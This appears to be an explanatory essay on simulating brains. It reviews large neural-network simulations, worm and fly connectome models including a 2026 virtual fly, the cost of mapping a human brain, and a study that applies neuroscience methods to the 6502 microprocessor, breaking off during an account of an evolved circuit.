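| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | 27 PC processors | 4.3 million | Statistics from cat visual cortex |
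| IBM, "cat-scale" cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | Hundreds | Statistics from animal cortex |
| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.6 million processor cores | 1,542 | Random, with links between regions modelled on a monkey's |
| NEST, K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | Random |
| NEST, JUQUEEN, 2018 | 520 million | 5.8 trillion | JUQUEEN supercomputer | 312 | Random |
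| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | — | K computer | 578 | General anatomy of the cerebellum |
| Macaque visual areas, 2021 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 1 GPU | About 500 | Statistics from macaque cortex |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | One person's brain scans, random in detail |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | About 32 | Atlases of the mouse brain |
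| Jülich and partners, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | — | Random |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | — | Brain scans, random in detail |

Izhikevich's own account, quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, describes a model of a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres on each side and parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also occur in real brains. It was a simplified version of a smaller model based on cat anatomy, according to Acamedia's *large brain simulations*, and its synapses could not learn. In fifty days the processors ran through about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles, or 350 for each synapse. This is somewhat above the top of Carlsmith's range for processing the spikes that arrive in one second, though a clock cycle isn't the same as a FLOP and many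 of the cycles were used to regenerate the wiring.

Neuron counts can be misleading. IBM's 2012 simulation had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron. The team said it had not built a biologically realistic brain, according to a report reposted in the Beowulf mailing list thread *human-scale neural network simulation*.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, also makes a large neuron count easier to reach. It contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but most of them are tiny cells with few inputs. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, could therefore simulate 68 billion neurons on the same machine where a random-network simulation had reached fewer than two billion seven years earlier.

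Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues also simulated a cat-sized cerebellum of more than a billion neurons in real time, on 1,280 specialised processors. According to *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network*, they arranged the model to suit the processors rather than to follow the brain's physiological structure. This layout contributed to their success.

### The quarrel over the cat

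In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced at a supercomputing conference that his team had simulated a cortex on the scale of a cat's. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for high-performance computing. A few days later Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate rat cortex in great detail, sent IBM an open letter. He called the claim a hoax and a "mass deception of the public", as Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reported.

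Markram's scientific objection was to the model's point neurons, which had no branches, no detailed ion channels (the pores that let current in and out of a cell), and synapses he called "totally trivial". He thought the model left out 99.999% of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). Modha had already conceded, before the announcement, that the simulation was not as powerful as a cat's brain "in terms of function". Both men therefore accepted that it could not do what a cat does, but they disagreed about whether it should be called a cat-scale brain at all.

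Markram's model had more detailed neurons, but it did not behave like a cat or a rat either. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* points out that neither group's model had senses or muscles, and that the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like an animal's behaviour. The article suggested that the two men compare their models to find out how much function the simpler neurons lose. That would have been more useful than the letter, though it is hard to see what they would have compared without any behaviour to measure.

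A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex shows how much computing power detailed neuron models need. A team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, using multi-compartment neurons. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, explains that the cells' properties and connections came from the institute's databases. Each Fugaku node simulated about 62 neurons, while each LineShine node in the CerebroSim run simulated 4.7 million point neurons. LineShine's nodes have a peak speed roughly 35 times higher, which explains only a small part of the difference. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse model, said it gave the team confidence that "much larger models" were possible. At 62 neurons per node, simulating a human brain would take 1.4 billion nodes like Fugaku's.

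### Human brains at full size

Lu, Du and colleagues based the wiring of their simulation on brain scans of the senior author, Jianfeng Feng (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022; journal version 2024). They divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies. Diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks. The program then chose the individual connections at random.

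The slowdown factor was 65 when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 at 15 times a second and 119 at 30. Computing time less than doubled when the neurons fired more than four times as often. If the trend holds at lower rates, the simulation would still be roughly fifty times slower than real time with almost no spikes. This weakens the assumption behind Carlsmith's lower estimates that a brain whose neurons rarely fire takes little computation to simulate, at least for software like this, because updating the neurons and coordinating thousands of processors takes time whether or not anything fires.

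To reach real time at the lowest firing rate, Lu and colleagues would need about 900,000 of their GPUs, even if communication got no harder as more were added. Newer chips are much faster, and the software could improve. But Modha predicted in 2009 that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, and five years after that date this run was still far from real time.

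The simulated brain was also simplified. Lu and colleagues gave cerebellar neurons, about four fifths of the total, an average of 100 inputs each and the others 1,000, although a real neuron can have 10,000. They attributed the low counts to the limited bandwidth of memory and communication. The model had no delays between neurons and could not learn. In a companion paper, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the group identified each GPU's memory as the bottleneck for adding neurons.

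CerebroSim has twice as many synapses and includes delays. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, the whole-brain simulation achieved 94% of the ideal gain in speed. They report about 2,900 seconds of computing for their main series of tests but not how much brain activity this covered, so the slowdown factor is unknown. Like Lu and colleagues, they left out learning, in their case because biologists know too little about how it works across the whole brain to set the parameters.

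A third effort plans to use JUPITER, a European supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reported that the team had shown a network could run there with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues published a smaller result in 2025. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the synapses planned for JUPITER. It used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operators don't allow larger jobs.

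For larger sizes, the team made a dry run on four GPUs. Each GPU built only the share of the network that it would hold in a much larger machine. This let them measure the memory and time needed for construction, but no neurons fired. They extrapolated from such tests to 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER. The projection is reasonable for memory, but is little help in estimating how fast a network of that size would run. No full run on JUPITER seems to have followed so far.

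### A monkey's visual cortex on one card

In 2021, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex ran a model of macaque visual cortex on a single GPU, which is the result that comes closest to the strong version. The model had previously needed a supercomputer. NVIDIA noted that the card was a TITAN RTX, which an enthusiast could buy for a desktop PC. It took about eight minutes to simulate one second.

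The macaque model simulated on a desktop machine has 4.13 million neurons, fewer than one in a thousand of the about six billion in a macaque's brain. It represents each of 32 visual areas by a patch of one square millimetre, with a natural density of neurons and synapses. In a real macaque, the largest of these areas, the primary visual cortex, covers roughly a thousand square millimetres.

The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the model has 24.2 billion synapses. Storing one byte per synapse would fill the card, and a usable entry takes several bytes. Knight and Nowotny made the model fit by not storing the synapses, a method they call procedural connectivity.

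The method relies on a random number generator, which starts from a number called a seed and calculates a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. When neuron 5,000 fires, the program turns 5,000 into a seed, uses the generator to draw the neuron's targets and the strengths of its synapses, delivers the spike and then discards the synapses. When the neuron fires again, the same seed yields the same synapses. Instead of storing every synapse, the program stores only the rules for generating them, such as how likely a cell of one type is to connect to a cell of another and how strong such connections usually are.

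This saves memory by doing more arithmetic, for which GPUs have ample capacity, and it adds surprisingly little computing time. When Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran the same macaque model with stored connections on 32 data-centre GPUs, it was about 15 times slower than real time. Each second of activity therefore took 480 seconds of GPU time, almost the same as Knight and Nowotny's eight minutes on one card. In Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021), Knight said his method was much slower than the newest supercomputers but estimated that it used about a tenth of the energy.

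Izhikevich's simulation also regenerated synapses instead of storing them, and CerebroSim can regenerate its fixed synapses from the identity of the neuron that fired and a few other numbers. In a test on part of the brain, compressing the index of connections reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 22%. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues write that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses either. Their own program does, which is one reason their largest run looks so small compared with the others.

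As with Izhikevich's model, this works only because the modellers made up the details of the wiring. If an experience strengthened one synapse of neuron 5,000, the generator would still return the old strength the next time the neuron fired. The program would have to store the change, and in a brain that has been learning for decades almost any synapse may have changed.

One card would not have enough memory for a human brain, even if it regenerated the wiring instead of storing it. It would still have to store the state of each neuron, and just two four-byte numbers for each of 86 billion neurons take up about 690 gigabytes. With enough memory, and if the work grew in proportion to the number of synapses, Knight and Nowotny's card would need about 24 days to simulate one second of a brain with 10^14 synapses. That is faster than in 2005, but still too slow for conversation.

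### What the simulated brains did

Lu and colleagues went further than most in comparing their model with a person. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity, and adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses until its predicted signals followed the real ones. While the subject rested, the average correlation reached 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. However, they used a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons, and a close match should be expected when the parameters are repeatedly adjusted to produce one.

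Next, Lu and colleagues tried a task in which the subject looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. They worked out from the subject's scans what input his visual cortex must have received and fed that, rather than the pictures, into the corresponding part of the model. The activity that spread from there matched the rest of his brain less well, with an average correlation of 0.53. A separate statistical formula, fitted to the real brain's activity, then turned the simulated activity into ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with the subject's own over 30 trials. This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries signals to roughly the right places, but not that the model found anything pleasant or could have given a rating without the formula.

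Yamaura and colleagues chose a simpler function, a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Their simulated cerebellum produced activity patterns like those recorded in animals. Of the very large models, this one has probably come closest to performing a recognisable function, and it helped that neuroscientists already knew fairly well what the cerebellum contributes to the reflex. Feng and colleagues compared normal activity with epilepsy. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, the epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters. This finding may be useful to doctors one day, but it involves no perception or decision.

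None of these models could have contained a particular person's memories. In the scans that Lu and colleagues used, only about four million pairs of blocks, 0.72% of those possible, had a measurable link. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, so each measured link represents roughly ten million of them. All finer detail came from general rules and a random-number generator. Nowotny, whose own method depends on such generators, told New Scientist that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

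Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, is more hopeful about size. He said that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". He may be right about their dynamics, since a model that includes all of a neuron's partners doesn't need artificial noise to stand in for missing ones. But the human-scale runs so far have given no sign that intelligence appears once there are enough neurons, and there was little reason to expect it from random wiring.

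The failure of these simulations to produce thought is not evidence that the hardware is insufficient, either. A language model with random numbers in place of its trained connection strengths would take just as much computing to run, but it would produce gibberish. The full-scale runs show that existing supercomputers can do the arithmetic for a human brain's worth of simple neurons and fixed synapses, at well below normal speed. No simulation with invented connections can show whether that arithmetic would produce thought if the connections were right.

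## Worms and flies: what happens when hardware is ample

Anatomists have traced the wiring of a few small animals, though not of a human brain, and simulating these animals' wiring takes little computing. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. At six bytes per synapse, the wiring fills 300 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the memory of one RTX 5090. Aoki, Matsukura and colleagues (2018), in *Cellomics approach for high-throughput functional annotation of Caenorhabditis elegans neural network*, count only 302 neurons in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but add that it is still hard to relate its neural networks to its behaviour. Nobody has a complete emulation of this worm yet, so a lack of computing power cannot be the only obstacle.

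### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argued that copying a brain requires a database of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours from moment to moment. A programmer who had both could run the rules on the database, and the simulation should behave like the brain even if no one could explain that behaviour. Copying a brain therefore requires data about it but hardly any knowledge of how its design works. Similarly, someone writing a Super Nintendo emulator has to know what each of the console's instructions does, but not how any of the games work.

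Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers would still need some understanding of the brain. They need theories of how neurons work to tell which measurements matter, and enough knowledge of what a brain does to recognise a faulty copy. The argument also assumes "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail the copy can be approximate. Computers have such a level, since an emulator can follow the bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them, but a turbulent fluid has none, because its smallest eddies affect the largest. If brains turned out to be like the fluid, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

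Computing power can make up for some missing knowledge, and a laboratory can afford enough of it to simulate a very small animal in great detail. The roadmap gives 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating the cell chemistry of a human brain. If the computation needed is proportional to the number of neurons, a worm would need about 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or a few hundred gaming cards. But the simulation would also need chemical concentrations that nobody has measured, and computing power can't supply them.

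### What the worm's wiring leaves open

John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combines parts of several worms, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

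Networks with the same wiring map can behave very differently. Suppose two neurons connect to each other, and at each step the activity of each becomes the other's previous activity multiplied by a strength, g. If g is 0.9, a burst of activity shrinks to 12% of its original size after twenty steps. If g is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. If one of the two connections is inhibitory, the activity swings above and below its resting level instead.

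Electron micrographs of a real worm leave it uncertain how strong many connections are and whether they excite or inhibit. For example, the neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that carries signals. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides. These can drift through tissue to neurons that share no synapse with the sender, so the connectome doesn't show where they go.

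In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural signals. They engineered worms whose neurons activate in response to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every thirty seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Using a strict statistical test, they detected a signal between the neurons in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%.

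They then repeated the experiment in a computer model, using the connectome for the strengths of the connections, gene expression for their signs, and standard assumptions for the timing. Real responses tended to be larger where the model predicted large ones. Overall, though, the model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time, without using the wiring at all.

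Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the model's connections to the measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. Signalling outside the synapses was one reason. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides in the usual way, fewer pairs of neurons responded and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. Some of the neuropeptide signals took less than a second. Carlsmith had expected such signals to add little to the brain's computation, partly because most of them are slow. The worm may depend on them more than larger animals do, but these results are a reason to be less sure of his assumption.

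The experiment had weaknesses. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, the same stimulus often produced different responses, and some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing. Still, the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, so better data improved the predictions without a new theory of how the worm works.

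### Models of the worm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated nervous system that can make a simulated body crawl. Signals travel from the nerves to the body but not back, so the virtual worm cannot react to anything it touches. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the nerves. Its simulated body has 96 muscles and wriggles in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does.

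BAAIWorm is probably the best worm model so far, but its builders had to guess a lot. It includes 136 of the 302 neurons, in considerable electrical detail. The builders checked five of them against direct electrical recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings of real worms. They did not require each connection to be excitatory or inhibitory as its known chemistry implies. Different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match does not show that the model's settings are the same as the worm's. Simulating movement towards a chemical also does not test the worm's other behaviours, such as sleeping, searching for lost food and learning to avoid a harmful smell.

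In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring what was missing by stimulating every neuron, recording how the others respond, and working out each neuron's output for any input. With that information, they hoped to simulate everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the plan assumes thousands of hours of experiments but has no published budget. By the standards of AI or particle physics this would be a small project, so a lack of money and coordination may explain some of the delay. No laboratory has all the necessary skills, and most grants are for narrower questions.

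Without modeling the biology, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's next activity from earlier activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about twenty seconds. They estimated from how quickly errors fell as they added data that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would only predict neural activity and would not sense anything or move a body.

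### From the fly's wiring to its behaviour

The connectome has been much more useful in the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain with more than 127,000 point neurons and the connections that anatomists had traced between them. They set the strength of the connection from one neuron to another with a simple rule:

strength = number of synapses × sign × W

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron probably excites others and −1 if it probably inhibits them. The team inferred this from predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. W is one number for the whole brain, and the only one they had to fit. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second brought the motor neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

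Shiu and colleagues then activated other sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. They mostly tested the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. In some experiments they recorded a neuron's activity, and in others they switched a neuron on or off and watched what the fly did. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also suggested that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which experiments supported.

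This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, no learning and neurons that stay silent unless something stimulates them. It conflicts less with the poor results in the worm than it seems to. Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring could predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the head, while Shiu's team mostly tested whether particular neurons mattered in two circuits that biologists already knew well. The worm's neurons also work differently, since many send graded signals instead of spikes. The fly's wiring may be enough to show which neurons take part in a reflex, but not to reproduce everything they do.

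Janne Lappalainen and colleagues replaced some of the missing data with knowledge of what a circuit is for. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Its wiring repeats across the eye in similar columns, so they could extend a detailed map of a small region to 721 columns and about 45,000 neurons. The map did not give the neurons' electrical properties or the strengths of their synapses. The team gave all neurons of one type the same values and trained the model to judge the speed and direction of movement in scenes from an animated film.

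After training, the model's neurons responded much as real ones do. Some reacted to light switching on and others to light switching off, and T4 and T5 cells preferred particular directions of movement. The results depended heavily on the correct wiring and signs. But the method works only if researchers already know the circuit's task, and they know this for motion detection but for few other circuits. It also produces a typical fly's visual system rather than any individual fly's.

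### The embodied fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows a taste towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust settles on it, then walks on and eats. Within days, the company's chief executive appeared to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

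A few days later the company explained how the fly worked, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Most of the parts came from other people's published research:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's model, wired according to the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, with real wiring and trained settings |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
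| Walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Neurons with known roles, with the size of their effects set by hand |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly. Two types of neuron steer, another sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, and they work in groups. The company compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

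Eon openly described limits that are hard to reconcile with the claim of an upload. It called the simulated fly's vision "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The brain model has no hunger, hormones or learning, although a real fly that has just eaten responds differently to sugar. The company also wrote that its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

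The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes rigorous testing of brain emulations, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that much of the fly's behavior came from its body. It argued that because the body could already walk and groom, even random signals could produce something that looks like a fly. The virtual world was so simple that there might be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The glowing neurons in the video could also mislead viewers, because they came from Lappalainen's visual model, not from the model steering the fly.

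The foundation is right about the walking, and Eon doesn't dispute it. Random signals would probably not bring the fly to its food very often, so the brain model may well help by turning a taste into a change of direction. But a few lines of code could do that too. A fairer test would shuffle the connectome's wiring, leave everything else unchanged and measure how much worse the fly performs. Eon's account doesn't include this comparison. The Carboncopies Foundation wants an even stricter test, in which the model's neurons have to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

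Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, was angrier. In a post on X, he accused the company of claiming a victory that belonged to future researchers to raise money from naive investors. He expected a real fly upload to take years or decades and a human one many decades, perhaps centuries. He wrote that the field most needs a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically. He also complained that neuroscientific understanding was advancing much more slowly than the technology. But his catalogue would consist mainly of measurements, and a laboratory could complete it without knowing how a fly decides where to go.

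Part of what Eon's fly lacked is now available. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete connectome of a male fruit fly, published in *Cell* in September 2026. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where circuits turn the brain's commands into leg and wing movements. A future model could use these circuits in place of some of the trained controllers, but its builders would still have to find out how strongly the neurons act on one another and on the muscles.

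### From a fly to a person

Mapping the male fly took a decade of collaboration, and a human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this is 0.00007% of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them in the original release.

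Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), at least an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, or 0.02 zettabytes. Storage is mainly a problem for mapping the brain, because a simulation wouldn't have to keep the images and would need only about 600 terabytes for the wiring and connection strengths.

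The imaging would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. Software then has to follow each nerve fibre from one slice to the next, and people have to correct its mistakes. This proofreading is the most expensive step. For one large neuron in a mouse's cortex, it takes about 40 hours and costs around $400. If human neurons cost the same, proofreading the 16 billion in the human cortex would cost $6.4 trillion.

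The price is falling quickly. People needed about 11 hours to reconstruct each neuron in an early project on the fly's brain, but only 19 minutes in a later one that relied more on AI. PATHFINDER, a newer AI system from Januszewski and his colleagues, reportedly lets proofreaders work 84 times as fast on good images of mouse tissue. If it did as well on the human cortex, the cost would drop to about $76 billion, which is very expensive for a scientific project but no longer sounds impossible.

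Recording the activity of a whole human brain looks much harder. No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in the worm. In larval zebrafish, which are transparent, researchers have reached about 80%, though they measure each neuron only about once a second and miss individual spikes. In mice they can record only about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, because light scatters too much to show single cells deep inside. In people, surgeons have recorded about a hundred neurons at once with a single probe, usually for ten to twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no one will ever be able to record every neuron in a human brain.

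Anyone who wants to emulate a human brain will therefore have to work out how its neurons behave from their structure. This may be possible, since Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength well. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning such rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to mammals. Januszewski and Jain report a first version of a suitable dataset, which combines the wiring and activity of the same larval zebrafish. No one knows whether rules from a week-old fish would hold for an adult human brain.

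### Is the missing ingredient data or understanding?

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Their field would receive the money for collecting that data, and one of them, Shiu, holds shares in Eon. But the evidence from small animals supports their conclusion. Cheap computers have been able to handle the worm's nervous system for many years, and its wiring has been public since 1986, but more computing power would not show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory.

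Researchers lack some understanding as well as data. They still can't say which biological details matter, or reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. But these gaps concern the brain's parts. A researcher could learn exactly how a synapse's size determines its strength and still not know how a fly chooses between eating and fleeing. The gaps are consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's argument, which always included understanding the components as a requirement.

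The worm and the fly are good evidence that data is the bottleneck for copying a brain, but much weaker evidence that the bottleneck is design knowledge. To test the second claim, researchers would need complete data on a system, and they don't yet have that for any biological system. With a complete record of the worm, they might build a working copy that nobody could explain, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect, or they might find the explanation obvious.

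Hardware can still affect the pace, because more computing power can speed up the collection of brain data even when the finished model would need only one graphics card to run. The team that mapped the cubic millimetre of human cortex used thousands of Google's AI chips to trace its cells, and proofreading became cheaper because the AI improved.

Researchers can also produce fly-like behaviour without a connectome. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to control a simulated fly's body, partly by rewarding it and partly by having it imitate recordings of real flies. The simulated fly could then walk, turn quickly in the air and fly along winding trenches without hitting the walls. The researchers needed to know how flies move, but not how a fly's nervous system produces the movements. The lack of a complete worm emulation is therefore poor evidence that engineers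 cannot build a machine with the abilities of a worm or a person.

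## Why evolved systems are hard to understand

Engineers have complete data on many computer chips, which no laboratory has for any brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the computer scientist Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording used an old chip to test whether such data would explain how a system works. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the chip, as if it were an animal's brain, and compared the results with its known design.

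### A processor examined like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers such as the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, Atari's game console. The Visual6502 team had stripped several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between the chip's 3,510 transistors, its tiny switches. Their simulation tracks the voltage on every wire and runs the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded what every transistor did while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the three games as if they were three behaviours of one animal.

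A textbook explains such a chip in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or changes the numbers in a few small stores called registers. To add two numbers, it sends them to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods would lead towards an account like this.

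One common method is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording tried this on a microprocessor. They locked each transistor "on" in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
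| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Each game is a program that the chip reads from memory, and no transistor is there just for one game. The 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which relate a neuron's firing rate to something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they showed as examples weren't directly involved in setting it. The transistors probably seemed tuned because both their activity and the brightness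 changed from one stage of the game to the next.

Correlations were no more helpful. Jonas and Kording took 64 transistors and found that most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the group behaved very differently from 64 independent switches. Real neurons show the same pattern, which neuroscientists often take as a clue to how the cells interact. It is a weak clue, because the chip shows the pattern even though its transistors interact in very simple ways. Averaging the activity within regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. They correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

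The last method, dimension reduction, looks for a few patterns that can be added together to approximate the activity of all the transistors. Jonas and Kording extracted six patterns and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the clock, which keeps the chip's parts in step, and another followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These are important features, but someone who discovered them would still not know that the chip carries out instructions.

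All these methods describe activity, and none searches for layers of parts within parts. Jonas and Kording give further reasons for the failure. Starting three games uses only some of the chip's abilities, and this kind of dimension reduction can only add patterns together, while transistors combine signals in more complicated ways. A theory would also have helped, because knowing that processors contain adders would have let them look for one.

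Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from processors to brains, because neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel and have far more inputs, and because evolution is nothing like a small team of designers. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It does exactly the same thing every time, and the experimenter can change any part of it. Brains also resemble processors in some ways, with modules that can switch their inputs and outputs and rhythms that may act as clocks. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

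This answer is convincing for correlations and rhythms, but less so for damage. A general-purpose processor uses the same adders for every game, whereas parts of a large brain are much more specialised, as Jonas and Kording point out. A stroke in one area can take away a person's speech but leave most other abilities intact. Jonas and Kording also applied each method once, without designing new experiments based on what they found. An investigator who could make the chip repeat a single addition would learn much more from disabling its transistors. They concluded only that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking".

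The same data were enough to build a working copy, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to be true of brains too. The simulation runs the games because its makers had the complete wiring and knew the one rule every transistor follows.

### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that had no designer, unlike the 6502, which had an orderly design for researchers to find. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced the circuit in 1996 with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. He used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings, and he confined the circuit to a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits fixed the settings of all 100 cells.

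The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was an electrical wave that repeated either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, and its output was supposed to stay at five volts for one tone and zero for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure periods roughly a hundred thousand times as long using only those cells.

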